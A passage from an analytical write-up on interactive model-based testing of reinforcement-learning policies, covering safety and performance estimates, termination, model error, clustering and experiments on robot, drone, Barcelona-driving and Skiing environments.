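If the property has no step limit, the number of passes depends on how quickly the values settle, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe note in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that linear programming, a general optimisation method, avoids this worst case, but that value iteration is often faster in practice. Brázdil and colleagues say that linear programming often performs worse than value iteration above a few thousand states, and that even value iteration runs out of time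 or memory beyond a few million. *Skiing*, with 2.2 million states, is close to that limit.

Brázdil and colleagues reduce the work by following likely paths from a starting state and updating the bounds only for the states along them. Their method sometimes needs to construct only a small part of the model, but it is designed to give an answer for one starting state, whereas IMT gives a verdict for every state.

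A tester who cares about only one starting state could also use COOL-MC, the software that Gross used for the bridge-repair policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that COOL-MC queries the policy in each state the policy can reach from the start and adds only the outcomes of the action it picks. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that COOL-MC therefore doesn't need to build the full MDP.

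The better choice depends on whether queries or computing power for analysing the model is scarcer. COOL-MC needs a query for every reachable state but analyses a smaller system. IMT can leave most states unqueried, but it has to build the full model and analyse it again in every round. For the bridges, each pass would cover about 51 million transitions. Querying a small network in the 27,856 states that the policy can reach probably takes less computation than that, but IMT could be the better choice if each query required a very large network or a physical experiment.

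### Building a model small enough to check

Someone must also supply IMT with the transition probabilities. For a game or a simulated floor, these may follow from the rules. Jansen and colleagues had to model other agents, such as robots sharing a warehouse with the robot they wanted to protect. They proposed counting how often these agents take each path in small test areas and turning the counts into probabilities.

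They also left out everything that affects only the reward. In Pac-Man, for example, each dot can be present or eaten, so 30 dots multiply the number of states by 2³⁰, or about a billion. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so a safety model doesn't need them. Jansen and colleagues report that their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full models.

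This simplification is riskier for testing than for shielding. A shield blocks the same dangerous actions regardless of which action the policy selects, but the policy's input includes the dots, so it may act differently depending on where they are. If the model leaves the dots out, one model state corresponds to up to a billion different inputs to the network, and a query shows what the policy does for only one of them.

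Small errors in the probabilities can also matter more than the decisions do. Volk and colleagues repeated the Orchard calculation with a die whose sides each had a probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6. The players' highest possible probability of winning was 0.80 when the die favoured them most and 0.43 when it favoured the raven most. In their analysis, these changes to the die affected the result much more than the players' strategy did.

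### Testing performance instead of safety

To test how well a policy performs, Pranger and colleagues replace the probability of staying safe with the expected total reward. The optimistic estimate becomes the highest expected reward that any policy agreeing with the queries could achieve:

$$e_{opt,R}(s,n) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; e_{opt,R}(s',n-1)$$

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and the estimate is 0 when no steps are left. The pessimistic estimate uses the minimum instead of the maximum. The tester sets the lowest acceptable reward, δ_R, and the largest acceptable difference between the estimates, ε_R. The loop works as before.

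In the game Orchard, if each round earns a reward of 1, the two estimates are 20.88 and 22.34, and the expected total falls between them depending on how the players choose. Every policy would therefore meet a requirement to last at least 20 rounds on average and fail a requirement of 23, so neither would require querying the policy. Querying is necessary only when the threshold lies between the two estimates.

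Pranger and colleagues tried the method on an agent that drives through part of Barcelona to the Sagrada Família. It has 100 steps to get there and must obey the one-way streets. It earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.01 per step. Suppose that at one crossing the shortest route takes 20 steps after a left turn and 60 after a right turn. The two choices are worth 0.80 and 0.40, and the difference gives the crossing a rank of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy that turns right there fails because that choice is worth only 0.40. A crossing where the wrong turn adds only four steps has a rank of 0.04.

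Repeated decisions are a bigger problem for performance tests than for safety tests, because an agent that idles on a safe tile forever stays safe but never arrives. If the model lets the agent idle in the street, one idle step lowers the score by 0.01 under the best continuation, so the state ranks low even if the next crossing puts the score at far greater risk than the street does. But a deterministic policy that idles there once will stay until its time runs out, losing 0.01 for every remaining step as well as the reward for arriving. The tester should therefore query such states, however low they rank, before concluding that the agent performs well.

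## What do the test verdicts prove?

IMT classifies many states as safe without querying the policy there. These verdicts are proven, but only for certain kinds of policy and only if the model is correct. The testing loop can also stop before every state has a verdict.

### Why the true probability lies between the estimates

IMT never deletes an action that the tested policy π takes, so π always remains among the policies that the model allows. If Πᵢ is the set of these policies after i rounds, then

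$$e_{pes}(s) = \min_{\sigma \in \Pi_i} p_\sigma(s) \;\le\; p_\pi(s) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma \in \Pi_i} p_\sigma(s) = e_{opt}(s)$$

Here p_σ(s) is the probability that policy σ stays safe when it starts in state s. The set can only shrink, so once a state has passed or failed, its verdict doesn't change in later rounds.

This argument doesn't depend on the ranking. A tester who queried states at random would get equally valid verdicts, only later. A bad ranking wastes queries, but it can't make an unsafe state pass. (The variant that judges whole clusters of states from a few test runs gives up this guarantee.)

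With a step limit, the estimates can be further apart than they need to be, because value iteration chooses an action separately for each number of remaining steps. Suppose a state has two actions. Action A crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Action B crashes with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes the agent to permanent safety. Over two steps, a deterministic policy stays safe with probability 0.81 if it picks A and 0.5 if it picks B. Value iteration gives a pessimistic estimate of 0.45 because it can choose A and then B. With a threshold of 0.5, the state stays undecided until the tester queries it, although every deterministic policy would pass.

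The verdicts are still correct, since the larger set of policies includes the tested one. The problem doesn't arise without a step limit, because policies with one fixed action per state are then enough to attain both the highest and the lowest probability, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* notes for the properties it checks.

### How a state passes without a query

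Before the tester queries any states, even a state in the middle of the robot's floor has a pessimistic estimate below 1, because the worst policy drives the robot into the lava. If the tester then queries every state from which a single action could put the robot in the lava, and the policy avoids that action each time, the worst remaining policy can move the robot anywhere on the floor but not into the lava. The unqueried states on the floor therefore all pass, whatever the policy does in them.

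When δ is 1, a state passes exactly when no combination of remaining actions and possible slips, however unlikely, leads from it to the lava. With a lower δ, a state can pass even if some combinations lead to the lava, as long as the total chance of reaching it is small enough.

A state fails when even the best remaining policy scores below the threshold δ. Pranger and colleagues write "at most" instead of "below", both in the text and in their appendix on performance, but then a state whose two estimates both equal δ would pass and fail at once.

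### When does the loop end?

Pranger and colleagues prove that IMT always terminates. If the tester queried every state, only one action would remain in each, so the model would be a Markov chain and the two estimates would be equal. With m new states queried per round, IMT ends after at most |S|/m rounds, rounded up, which is 20 for the robot and 52 for the drone.

The proof holds only if every round queries at least one new state. This may not happen if the tester skips states with ranks close to 0, as Pranger and colleagues did in the robot experiment. All the remaining ranks may fall below the cutoff while the estimates are still far apart, leaving the loop with no state to query before it has met its stopping condition. IMT still reached a verdict for every state in the robot experiment, but that isn't guaranteed in other environments.

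The stopping condition can be met before every state has a verdict. Pranger and colleagues used ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.95 for the drone. If a state's estimates were 0.93 and 0.97, the difference would be small enough to stop, but the state would neither pass nor fail. A tester who wants the state space fully divided into safe and unsafe regions should continue until no state is undecided.

### Small ranks can add up

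Skipping low-ranked states can leave a large total risk untested. Pranger and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from their definitions. For example, suppose an agent passes through 100 states in a row. Each offers a safe action and one that crashes with probability 0.01, and unless the agent crashes, both lead to the next state. If the agent acts safely afterwards, one risky action lowers its chance of survival by only 0.01, so every state has a rank of 0.01. But a policy that takes the risky action every time survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

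The estimates for the first state are therefore 1 and 0.37. A tester who skipped ranks below 0.02 would make no queries and could not tell a perfect policy from one that crashes in 63 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 0.95, the policy can take the risky action at most five times.

More generally, suppose no state has a rank above r, however many steps are left. The worst policy's first action then costs at most r under the best continuation, and the rest of the difference between the estimates comes from the remaining n − 1 steps. Repeating the argument for each step gives

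$$e_{opt}(s,n) - e_{pes}(s,n) \le n\,r$$

To be sure of a difference below 0.05 over 200 steps, the tester can skip only ranks below 0.00025. Without a step limit, no cutoff above zero is safe. For example, the estimates for the hovering drone would still be 1 and 0 even if hovering were a thousand times less risky.

### What if every rank is zero?

If the property is never to enter the unsafe region, over unlimited time, then zero ranks everywhere do force the two estimates to agree. Pranger and colleagues don't state this result, but the proof is short. Treat the unsafe region as a trap, so that the optimistic estimate is 0 from the moment the agent enters it. If every rank is zero, all available actions in a state have the same value, so no action changes the optimistic estimate on average. Whatever policy σ the agent follows, and for any number of steps k,

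$$e_{opt}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[e_{opt}(s_k)\big] \le \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\text{safe for the first } k \text{ steps})$$

The inequality holds because the optimistic estimate is 0 after a crash and at most 1 otherwise. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches the probability that σ stays safe forever. Even the worst policy therefore does as well as the optimistic estimate, and the tester can stop.

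The result fails for the property "reach the goal". Suppose the agent can either "go", which takes it to the goal, or "wait", which leaves it in place. An agent that waits now can still go later, so both actions have an optimistic value of 1 and the rank is zero. But a policy that always waits never reaches the goal, so the pessimistic estimate is 0. The proof fails at the inequality because the optimistic estimate stays at 1 while the agent waits, even though it hasn't reached the goal. The state where the agent waits is an *end component*, a set of states in which a policy can keep the agent forever.

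A step limit can cause the same problem for safety, because IMT ranks each state only with the full number of steps remaining. Suppose the limit is two steps, and the only action in state t leads to state s. In s, one action crashes at once, and the other crashes one step later. With two steps left, both crashes fall within the limit, so s has rank 0. But an agent that starts in t reaches s with one step left, so the slower crash comes too late to count. The estimates for t are therefore 1 and 0, although no state has a rank above 0. Ranking each state for every number of remaining steps would solve this, because the bound above, with r = 0, would then make the estimates equal. In tests with a step limit, such as the 200 steps in *Skiing*, a tester should not take zero ranks in all states as proof that the estimates are equal.

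### Is the choice of tests optimal?

Pranger and colleagues' claim that IMT selects tests optimally is true by definition, as discussed earlier. In one case IMT also needs the fewest queries, although they do not show this. Suppose δ is 1, time is unlimited, and the policy stays safe starting from every state where that is possible. Then the tester has to query exactly the states that start with a rank above 0 and haven't already failed.

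Each of these states offers at least one action that could lead to disaster. A method that learns about the policy only through queries must query each of these states before passing it, because the policy might choose that action. Once the tester has queried all of these states, in any order, every other state passes too.

If the policy is flawed, the order of queries can greatly change how many are needed. Suppose a thousand states each offer two actions, one that crashes for certain and one that leads to a shared state y. In y, one action is safe and the other crashes with probability 0.9. The thousand states have a rank of 1 and y has a rank of 0.9, so IMT queries y last. If the policy goes to y from each of the thousand states and takes the bad action there, IMT needs 1,001 queries. Starting with y would take only one, because once y is found to be unsafe, neither action in the other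 states is safe and they all fail.

Starting with y adds no queries even if the policy acts safely there, because the tester then needs 1,001 queries in either order. A ranking that also counted how many undecided states depend on a decision would do better in this example but would take more computation in each round.

### When the model is slightly wrong

The verdicts are proofs about the model, so they apply to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the probabilities for each action are off by at most η in *total variation*, meaning that the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most η. At each step, the model and the real environment then behave alike with probability at least 1 − η. Over n steps they behave alike throughout with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ, so

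$$\big|p_{\text{real}}(s,n) - p_{\text{model}}(s,n)\big| \le 1 - (1-\eta)^n \le n\eta$$

Over 200 steps, even a 0.001 error per step means the safety probability could be off by up to 0.2 under the simple bound nη, or 0.18 under the tighter one. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) similarly tightens a standard result about expected rewards. It shows that the older bound is the best linear approximation for small errors but becomes too loose for larger ones.

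For a threshold of 0.95, the tester would need a pessimistic estimate of 0.95 + 0.18 = 1.13 to allow for the error. No state could pass, because a probability can't exceed 1. If η were 0.0001, the allowance would be 0.02, and an estimate of 0.97 would be enough. These allowances assume the worst case, since an error that only moves probability from one harmless tile to another doesn't affect safety.

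Over unlimited time there is no such bound. If a model treats hovering as safe but the drone crashes once in a million steps, the model gives a drone that hovers forever a safety probability of 1, when the true value is 0. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) studies when one state can stand in for another that behaves almost identically. Small differences in the probabilities have a limited effect on properties over a fixed number of steps, but can have a large effect over unlimited time if the goal is reachable from only one of the two states.

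With δ = 1 and unlimited time, the verdicts depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The verdicts for the robot would be the same if an attempt to move forward on a slippery tile succeeded with probability 5/9 instead of 3/9. But they could be wrong if the model left out a way the robot can slip.

A policy can be unsafe even when the calculation used to verify it is correct. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* analyses a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, using an MDP built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieves the highest survival probability possible in that model. But it relies mainly on earlier doses and much less on changes in the patient's condition, so it may not work for patients unlike those in the data.

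Each state in this model is also a group of similar patients. The network receives only the group's average readings, so a query doesn't show what the policy would do for every patient in the group.

### Using ranges instead of exact probabilities

Marzari and colleagues point out that most verification methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. One remedy is an *interval MDP*, which gives a range for each transition probability. If a robot slipped in 30 of 100 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability of slipping would run from about 0.21 to 0.40. To be confident about all the ranges at once, the tester must widen each one.

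Pranger and colleagues plan to learn the MDP while the policy trains. IMT could use the ranges by letting the environment, too, behave as badly as they allow:

$$e_{pes}(s,n) = \min_a \; \min_{P \in I(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, e_{pes}(s',n-1)$$

Here I(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities that fit the ranges for action a in state s. The optimistic estimate uses the maximum in both places. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the policy's real safety probability lies between the two estimates. The model checker Storm already supports interval MDPs, according to Volk and colleagues.

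However, testing would no longer be guaranteed to terminate. Even after the tester had queried every state, the estimates would still differ, because the data don't determine the probabilities exactly. The tester would then need more observations of the environment, since it would have no states left to query.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to block dangerous actions during training. In its example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the user tolerates 20 per cent. A shield that uses the upper bound blocks the action, while one that uses the lower bound allows it. A tester would call the case undecided and collect more data. As the agent explores, the ranges narrow and the shield becomes less restrictive.

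The ranges can be too wide to be useful if a tester estimates each probability separately. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, narrow them by using the fact that many transitions depend on the same unknown quantities. In their introductory example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command gets through is

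$$v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$$

where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. Observations at one position therefore also reveal something about all the others, including positions that the rover never visited.

The experiments covered several benchmarks, with 100,000 simulated runs for each and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. The table shows the resulting bounds on the probability that one fixed policy meets its specification. The simpler method shares data only between transitions whose formulas are identical.

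| Benchmark | States | Simpler method | Using shared quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, small | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Aircraft, large | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover, small | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover, large | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

For the small rover model, the simpler method can't show that the policy ever succeeds. With the shared quantities, the policy would pass at thresholds below 0.488, fail at thresholds above 0.515, and be undecided only between them. For the large rover model, using the shared quantities took about 38 minutes instead of 36.

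The method can also reveal a wrong model. Sometimes no values of the unknown quantities fit all the ranges at once. This is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong, because it happens with probability at most 0.001 if they are correct. In that case, Schnitzer and colleagues use the simpler ranges instead.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

Ranges estimated from data can't prove that something is impossible. If the robot has taken an action on a certain tile 3,000 times and never slid into the lava, the probability of sliding in could still be about 0.001. A tester with δ = 1 could then never pass a state where the policy takes that action.

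*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a general limit on checking a proposed proof that a fixed policy reaches its goal with probability 1. No amount of sampling can verify such a proof in every unknown MDP, because a transition might be too rare to show up. Verification becomes possible if the tester knows a positive lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities.

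In the robot example, the smallest transition probability is 1/9, so the chance of missing a particular transition in y attempts is at most (8/9)^y. The model has at most 2,156 transitions, so if the tester tries each action in each state 105 times, the chance of missing at least one is below 1 per cent. That makes about 144,000 attempts, compared with 196 queries for the whole policy, so learning the model could take far more effort than testing the policy.

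*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a common workaround is to assume a minimum probability, and proves that a shield computed from a learned model is also sound for the unknown environment. Brorholt and colleagues instead assume that the tester knows which transitions are possible and only has to estimate how likely they are. That assumption is realistic for a game or a warehouse floor, but less so for a hospital.

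A missed transition can also distort the analysis of loops. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) treats each end component as a single state, which prevents errors caused by endless waiting. But if the data lack a transition out of a loop, the algorithm may treat an action as staying inside the loop when it can lead out.

A tester can also aim for a guarantee that covers a fixed number of steps and holds only with high probability. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does this for deterministic policies in environments with unknown dynamics. Its probability that a whole run is safe accounts for the uncertainty about the environment.

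### Policies that act randomly or have a memory

IMT deletes all but one action in each queried state, which is correct only if the policy always takes that action there. Pranger and colleagues leave policies that choose at random to future work, but model checkers can already analyse such policies when every action probability is available. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines the policy's probabilities with those of the environment:

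$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s')$$

IMT could do the same in each queried state by replacing all the actions there with a single action that has these averaged probabilities. If the policy moves the robot forward beside the lava with probability 0.1 and otherwise turns it away, the robot stays safe with probability at most 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.97. The state could then pass at δ = 0.95 but not at δ = 1.

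The estimates for unqueried states need no change if the policy chooses actions at random. The value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, so it can't be better than the best action or worse than the worst. But each query has to return the policy's action probabilities. If the tester sees only one randomly chosen action per query, the policy could still have up to a 3 per cent chance of moving forward even if 100 queries never return "forward".

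Testers can also treat a random policy as deterministic, but then the result applies only to the deterministic version. Gross checked a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. It was trained with PPO, a method that normally learns action probabilities, but the analysis assigned one order to each state. Within 200 steps, the blood bank ran out of platelets with probability 2.9 per cent and filled its storage with probability 1.1 per cent. Both figures would have to be recomputed if the software drew each order at random from the learned probabilities.

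Memory is a bigger obstacle, because a policy with a memory might turn away from the lava on its first visit to a tile and drive forward on its second. One query would show only the turn, so IMT would delete "forward" and could wrongly pass the state. If time is unlimited, verdicts from before the first query remain valid, because they cover everything an agent could do, with or without a memory. For later verdicts, the tester would have to include the memory's contents in the state. Even a memory of ten yes-or-no values would increase the robot's states from 196 to about 200,000.

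## How much testing effort does the ranking save?

A tester who queries states at random gets the same proofs as one who follows the ranking, but takes longer. In 2024, Pranger and colleagues measured the difference on ten policies in four environments, using a single thread on an ordinary computer. They compared IMT with two baselines. MT runs the same model-based loop but queries the states in random order. RT uses no model and instead starts the policy in random states, lets it act for a few steps and reports every violation.

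### Two policies for the robot

Two policies were trained for the robot on the slippery floor, each for 500,000 steps. The first always started training runs from the same state, and the second started from random states.

IMT classified all 196 states for the first policy with 33 queries in five rounds. It found 145 states safe and 51 failing. The failing states include any from which no policy could stay safe. Over ten repetitions, MT on average had to query almost every state to get the same result.

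For the second policy, IMT finished after one round of at most ten queries and found the policy safe wherever safety was possible. The initial ranking doesn't depend on the policy, so IMT must have used most of the 33 queries for the first policy to trace its mistakes backwards from the lava. Random starting states may well have made the second policy safer, but one policy of each kind isn't enough to show that.

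MT does so badly here because, with a safety threshold of 1, a single unqueried state beside the lava can keep almost the whole floor undecided. The tester therefore has to wait for the last critical state to come up. If k of N states are necessary and the tester queries in random order, the last of them comes up on average at query number

$$\frac{k\,(N+1)}{k+1}$$

With k = 33 necessary states among N = 196, testing in random order reaches the last necessary state at about query 191 on average. With only ten necessary states, it would still take until about query 179. The sixfold saving in queries therefore depends on requiring a verdict in every state, the requirement on which random order does worst.

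A fairer baseline would query states in random order but skip those with a rank of 0. For the second policy, which made no avoidable mistakes, this baseline would have needed no more queries than IMT, because the order of the critical states would have made no difference. The saving there came from separating critical states from routine ones. Pranger and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so their results don't show how much the exact order contributes for a flawed policy.

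### The drone in gusty wind

In the second environment, which has 25,517 states, a drone has to reach a goal without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. The threshold is 0.95. The researchers tested five policies, each for a different wind strength. Badings and colleagues had designed these policies to be safe and had computed them without deep reinforcement learning, using a control-design method that works on a simplified model of the drone.

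At the three lowest noise levels, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, IMT proved the policies safe in every state from which safety was possible. It found 15 avoidable unsafe states at noise 0.75 and 775 at noise 1.0. Those 15 are about 0.06 per cent of all states, so a tester picking states at random would examine about 1,600 on average before reaching one. IMT should be good at finding such rare defects, and it did find these. We can't tell how quickly, because the plots of failing states over time combine avoidable failures with unavoidable ones.

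The ranking also saved time at every noise level:

| Noise | IMT | MT | MT time ÷ IMT time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 s | 1,793 s | 6.7 | 25 min |
| 0.25 | 320 s | 2,227 s | 7.0 | 32 min |
| 0.5 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s | 2.0 | 22 min |
| 0.75 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s | 2.1 | 24 min |
| 1.0 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s | 1.7 | 27 min |

MT took about 7 times as long as IMT at the lowest noise level and 1.7 times as long at the highest, though the number of minutes saved hardly changed. Over that range, MT's time rose 2.2-fold and IMT's ninefold. MT makes 500 queries per round, so it can't need more than 52 rounds at any noise level. If it needed nearly that many throughout, its rounds must have become slower, probably because stronger gusts give each action more possible outcomes. Slower rounds would affect IMT too, but they leave a factor of about four in its increase unexplained, which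 suggests that IMT needed more rounds.

The ranking's advantage over random order shrinks as noise increases, probably because strong gusts can carry the drone into a building from further away, which makes more decisions critical. In calm air, most states are routine and the ranking can skip them, but stronger gusts leave fewer to skip. The policies' mistakes can't be the main reason, because IMT's time quadrupled between noise 0.25 and 0.5, and neither of those policies had any avoidable unsafe states.

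### Where the time goes

For two of the comparisons, Pranger and colleagues report how long the model checking and the queries took. The last column but one in this table is what remains of the total. (Their text assigns the drone's figures to noise 0.25, but the totals match those for noise 0.1.)

| Test | Model checking | Queries | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, IMT | 1.11 s | 0.11 s | 11.07 s | 12.29 s |
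| Robot, MT | 3.21 s | 0.41 s | 22.00 s | 25.62 s |
| Drone, IMT | 74 s | 0.02 s | 196 s | 270 s |
| Drone, MT | 185 s | 0.02 s | 1,608 s | 1,793 s |

Queries took almost none of the running time in the drone experiment. If MT queried nearly all the states, each query took less than a millionth of a second, compared with two or three thousandths of a second for the robot's neural network. That speed suggests the drone's policy is a stored table of actions, so the experiment doesn't show how long querying a large network would take.

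The ranking therefore saved the drone's tester about 25 minutes, but no noticeable query time. Fewer queries meant fewer rounds, and each round adds a fixed amount of time. Model checking made up only about 7 per cent of the time saved, and the rest was in "everything else", which the paper doesn't itemise. It may include deleting actions and passing the changed model from the Python program to the model checker. If a better implementation removed all of this overhead, IMT's advantage would fall from 6.7 to 2.5 for the drone but rise from 2.1 to 3.0 for the robot.

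### Querying everything at once

MT is slow because it unnecessarily recalculates the estimates after every few queries. If queries take little time, a tester could query every state first and then analyse the resulting Markov chain once. This would also give a proven verdict for every state.

Pranger and colleagues did not time this option, but rough estimates from their figures suggest that it, the simplest method, would have been the fastest in both tests. For the robot, MT needed about 20 rounds, averaging about 1.3 seconds each excluding queries. One round plus about 0.4 seconds to query all 196 states would take about 1.7 seconds, compared with 12.3 for IMT. For the drone at noise 0.1, an MT round took about 35 seconds on average and the queries took almost no time, compared with 270 seconds for IMT.

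IMT becomes faster when queries are slow enough. Suppose IMT spends a time C_IMT on everything except queries and makes N queries, while a single analysis takes C₁ and requires a query in each of the |S| states. If one query takes time q, IMT wins when

$$C_{IMT} + Nq < C_1 + |S|\,q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C_{IMT} - C_1}{|S| - N}$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is (12.2 − 1.3)/(196 − 33), or about 0.07 seconds. The actual queries were 20 to 30 times faster. For the drone, a query would have to take at least 9 milliseconds at noise 0.1 and 92 milliseconds at noise 1.0 for IMT to save time. If each query took a minute, because someone had to set up a physical robot in each state, testing the first robot policy would take about 33 minutes with IMT and over three hours with a query in every state.

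Queries would take up most of IMT's own running time only if they were much slower. For the robot, each query would have to take more than about 0.37 seconds.

### Driving through Barcelona

The third environment is a street map of Barcelona with 426 states, and the test is whether the agent reaches the Sagrada Família within 100 steps. Pranger and colleagues trained two policies from random starting states and made 15 queries per round.

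The first policy did well in most of the city but took wrong turns at several crossings and couldn't arrive in time from there. IMT took 24.7 seconds to classify all the states, and MT took 36.8. The second policy was optimal everywhere. IMT needed nine rounds and at most 135 queries to prove this, but both methods took about 9.8 seconds.

The paper doesn't explain why the ranking saved no time for the second policy. MT would have needed up to 29 rounds to query every state, so either it finished early or its rounds were faster than IMT's. Finishing early is plausible, because both methods can skip stretches of road between crossings, where the agent has no real choice of route. Either way, a ranking can't be assumed to save time, particularly in a small environment.

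### Testing one state in five

In the Atari game *Skiing*, a player steers down a slope and has to avoid trees and poles. The model has about 2.2 million states, so even the highest-ranked states can be too many to test one by one. Pranger and colleagues therefore grouped similar states into clusters and tested only some states in each. This version of IMT replaces the queries in each round with four steps:

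1. Take all states whose rank exceeds a cutoff, which was 0.8 for *Skiing*.
2. Group them by their position, speed, ski angle and rank. The researchers used k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average.
3. Pick a fixed share of each cluster at random, here 20 per cent, and run the policy from each of these states for a number of steps.
4. If any run violates the safety property, mark the whole cluster as failing. Otherwise, mark the whole cluster as safe.

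The program then changes the model so that the agent can't leave a state in any of these clusters. It treats the failing clusters as safety violations and recalculates the estimates for all other states.

If one run fails, the whole cluster is treated as unsafe, because the tester doesn't know which of the untested states share the problem. When four runs out of five succeed, the failure may be an isolated mistake, or it may be at the edge of a dangerous area that covers half the cluster. Treating all of the states as unsafe avoids passing the dangerous ones but fails some safe ones.

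Larger clusters make this price higher. Suppose 2 per cent of the important states are unsafe and lie scattered at random among the others.

| Average cluster size | States tested per cluster | Chance that a cluster fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 20 | 33% |
| 150 | 30 | 45% |

At a cluster size of 150, nearly half of the clusters would fail, although 98 per cent of the states in them are safe. In practice, unsafe states tend to lie close together and end up in the same clusters, so the effect should be weaker. But each wrongly failed cluster makes the states that lead to it look more critical. IMT then has to test those states in the next round, so larger clusters need more tests even though the tested share stays at 20 per cent.

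The *Skiing* results follow this pattern. Pranger and colleagues tried the four cluster sizes in the table, and the smallest did best, reducing the number of tests by up to a factor of five compared with IMT without clustering. Testing one state in five should save about this much, so the saving comes from the sampling and not from a better ranking. The policy avoided every collision unless the test placed it too close to an obstacle.

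The total time fell much less than the number of tests did. Without clustering, IMT took 127 minutes, of which model checking took 59 and running the policy 36. With clustering, it took 86 minutes, of which model checking took 40 and running the policy 8.5. The paper gives this single set of times for all four sizes. Clustering cut the time spent running the policy to about a quarter but the total time only to about two thirds, because model checking and the other steps still took most of the time.

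*Skiing* is still the best example of how many states the ranking can leave untested. The plots extend to about 60,000 tests, which is less than 3 per cent of the states. Running the policy from all 2.2 million states would take roughly 22 hours at the speed of the version without clustering. Querying the policy once per state would be much quicker. At two milliseconds per query, the speed of the robot's network, it would take about 73 minutes, plus one round of model checking. The actual time could be longer, because each query also needs the right game screen for its state. Still, a proof covering every state might not take much longer than the 86 minutes that clustering took without providing a proof.

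### What a cluster can hide

Clustering gives up the guarantee because an unsafe state can go untested. If a cluster has K states, u of them unsafe, and the tester picks t at random, the chance of missing all the unsafe ones is

$$\binom{K-u}{t} \bigg/ \binom{K}{t}$$

Testing 5 out of 25 states misses a single unsafe state with probability 20/25, or 80 per cent. If there are five unsafe states, it misses all of them 29 per cent of the time, and if there are ten, about 6 per cent of the time.

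Larger clusters make only common mistakes easier to catch. If a fifth of the states are unsafe, the chance of missing them all falls from 29 per cent in a cluster of 25 to about 1 in 2,000 in a cluster of 150. If only one state is unsafe, the chance of missing it is 80 per cent at either size, because the tester examines the same share of states.

These figures assume that a run from an unsafe state always reveals the problem. If the robot moves forward beside the lava and slips into it in only one run in three, the tester has to pick that state and the robot has to slip during the test. The chance of detecting a single bad state in a cluster of 25 is then 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7 per cent. A run can also miss a problem by ending a few steps before the crash would have happened.

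A missed mistake affects other verdicts because the program treats every state in a passing cluster as permanently safe. A state from which the policy is certain to reach the missed one may then pass as well. A wrongly failed cluster spreads its error in the same way, so with clustering, neither safe nor failing verdicts are proofs. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can miss unsafe behaviour. They expect it to catch most problems if the policy acts alike in similar states, but they do not report how many of the verdicts for *Skiing* were wrong. Comparing those verdicts with the ones from IMT without clustering would have been a partial check.

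The cutoff of 0.8 could also hide mistakes. If every action has one certain outcome, a state's rank can only be 0 or 1, and the cutoff hides none. But if outcomes depend on chance, a state where one action is safe and another crashes half the time has a rank of 0.5. The tester would skip this state, even though the worse action violates a safety threshold of 1.

A tester who needs proofs could still use clustering first to find failures early, then start again from the original model and query individual states. That would lose some of the saving, but wrong verdicts from clustering would not carry over.

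### Why failed runs and failing states are different counts

RT looks very weak in these experiments. For the robot, it found only a few of the failing states. But a failed run differs from a failing state, so the counts don't measure how much better IMT is.

For the drone, RT had a budget of 50,000 queries and a limit of three steps per run, enough for at least 16,667 runs. On average, it reported 613 failed runs at noise 0.75 and 1,120 at noise 1.0. The figure for noise 0.75 is about 40 times the number of avoidable unsafe states that IMT found. But many of RT's runs may have started in states from which no policy could have met the threshold, so this doesn't mean RT is 40 times better. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a test no policy can pass gives no information about the quality of the policy being tested. They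 keep a test only if at least one of several trained policies passes it.

A failed run from a solvable state isn't conclusive either. The drone's threshold of 0.95 allows a crash in one run out of 20. If the drone crashed within three steps with probability 0.04 from every state, and never afterwards, every state would pass, but RT would still report about 670 failures in 16,667 runs. RT's three-step runs would also miss any crash on the fourth step, whereas IMT's verdicts cover unlimited time.

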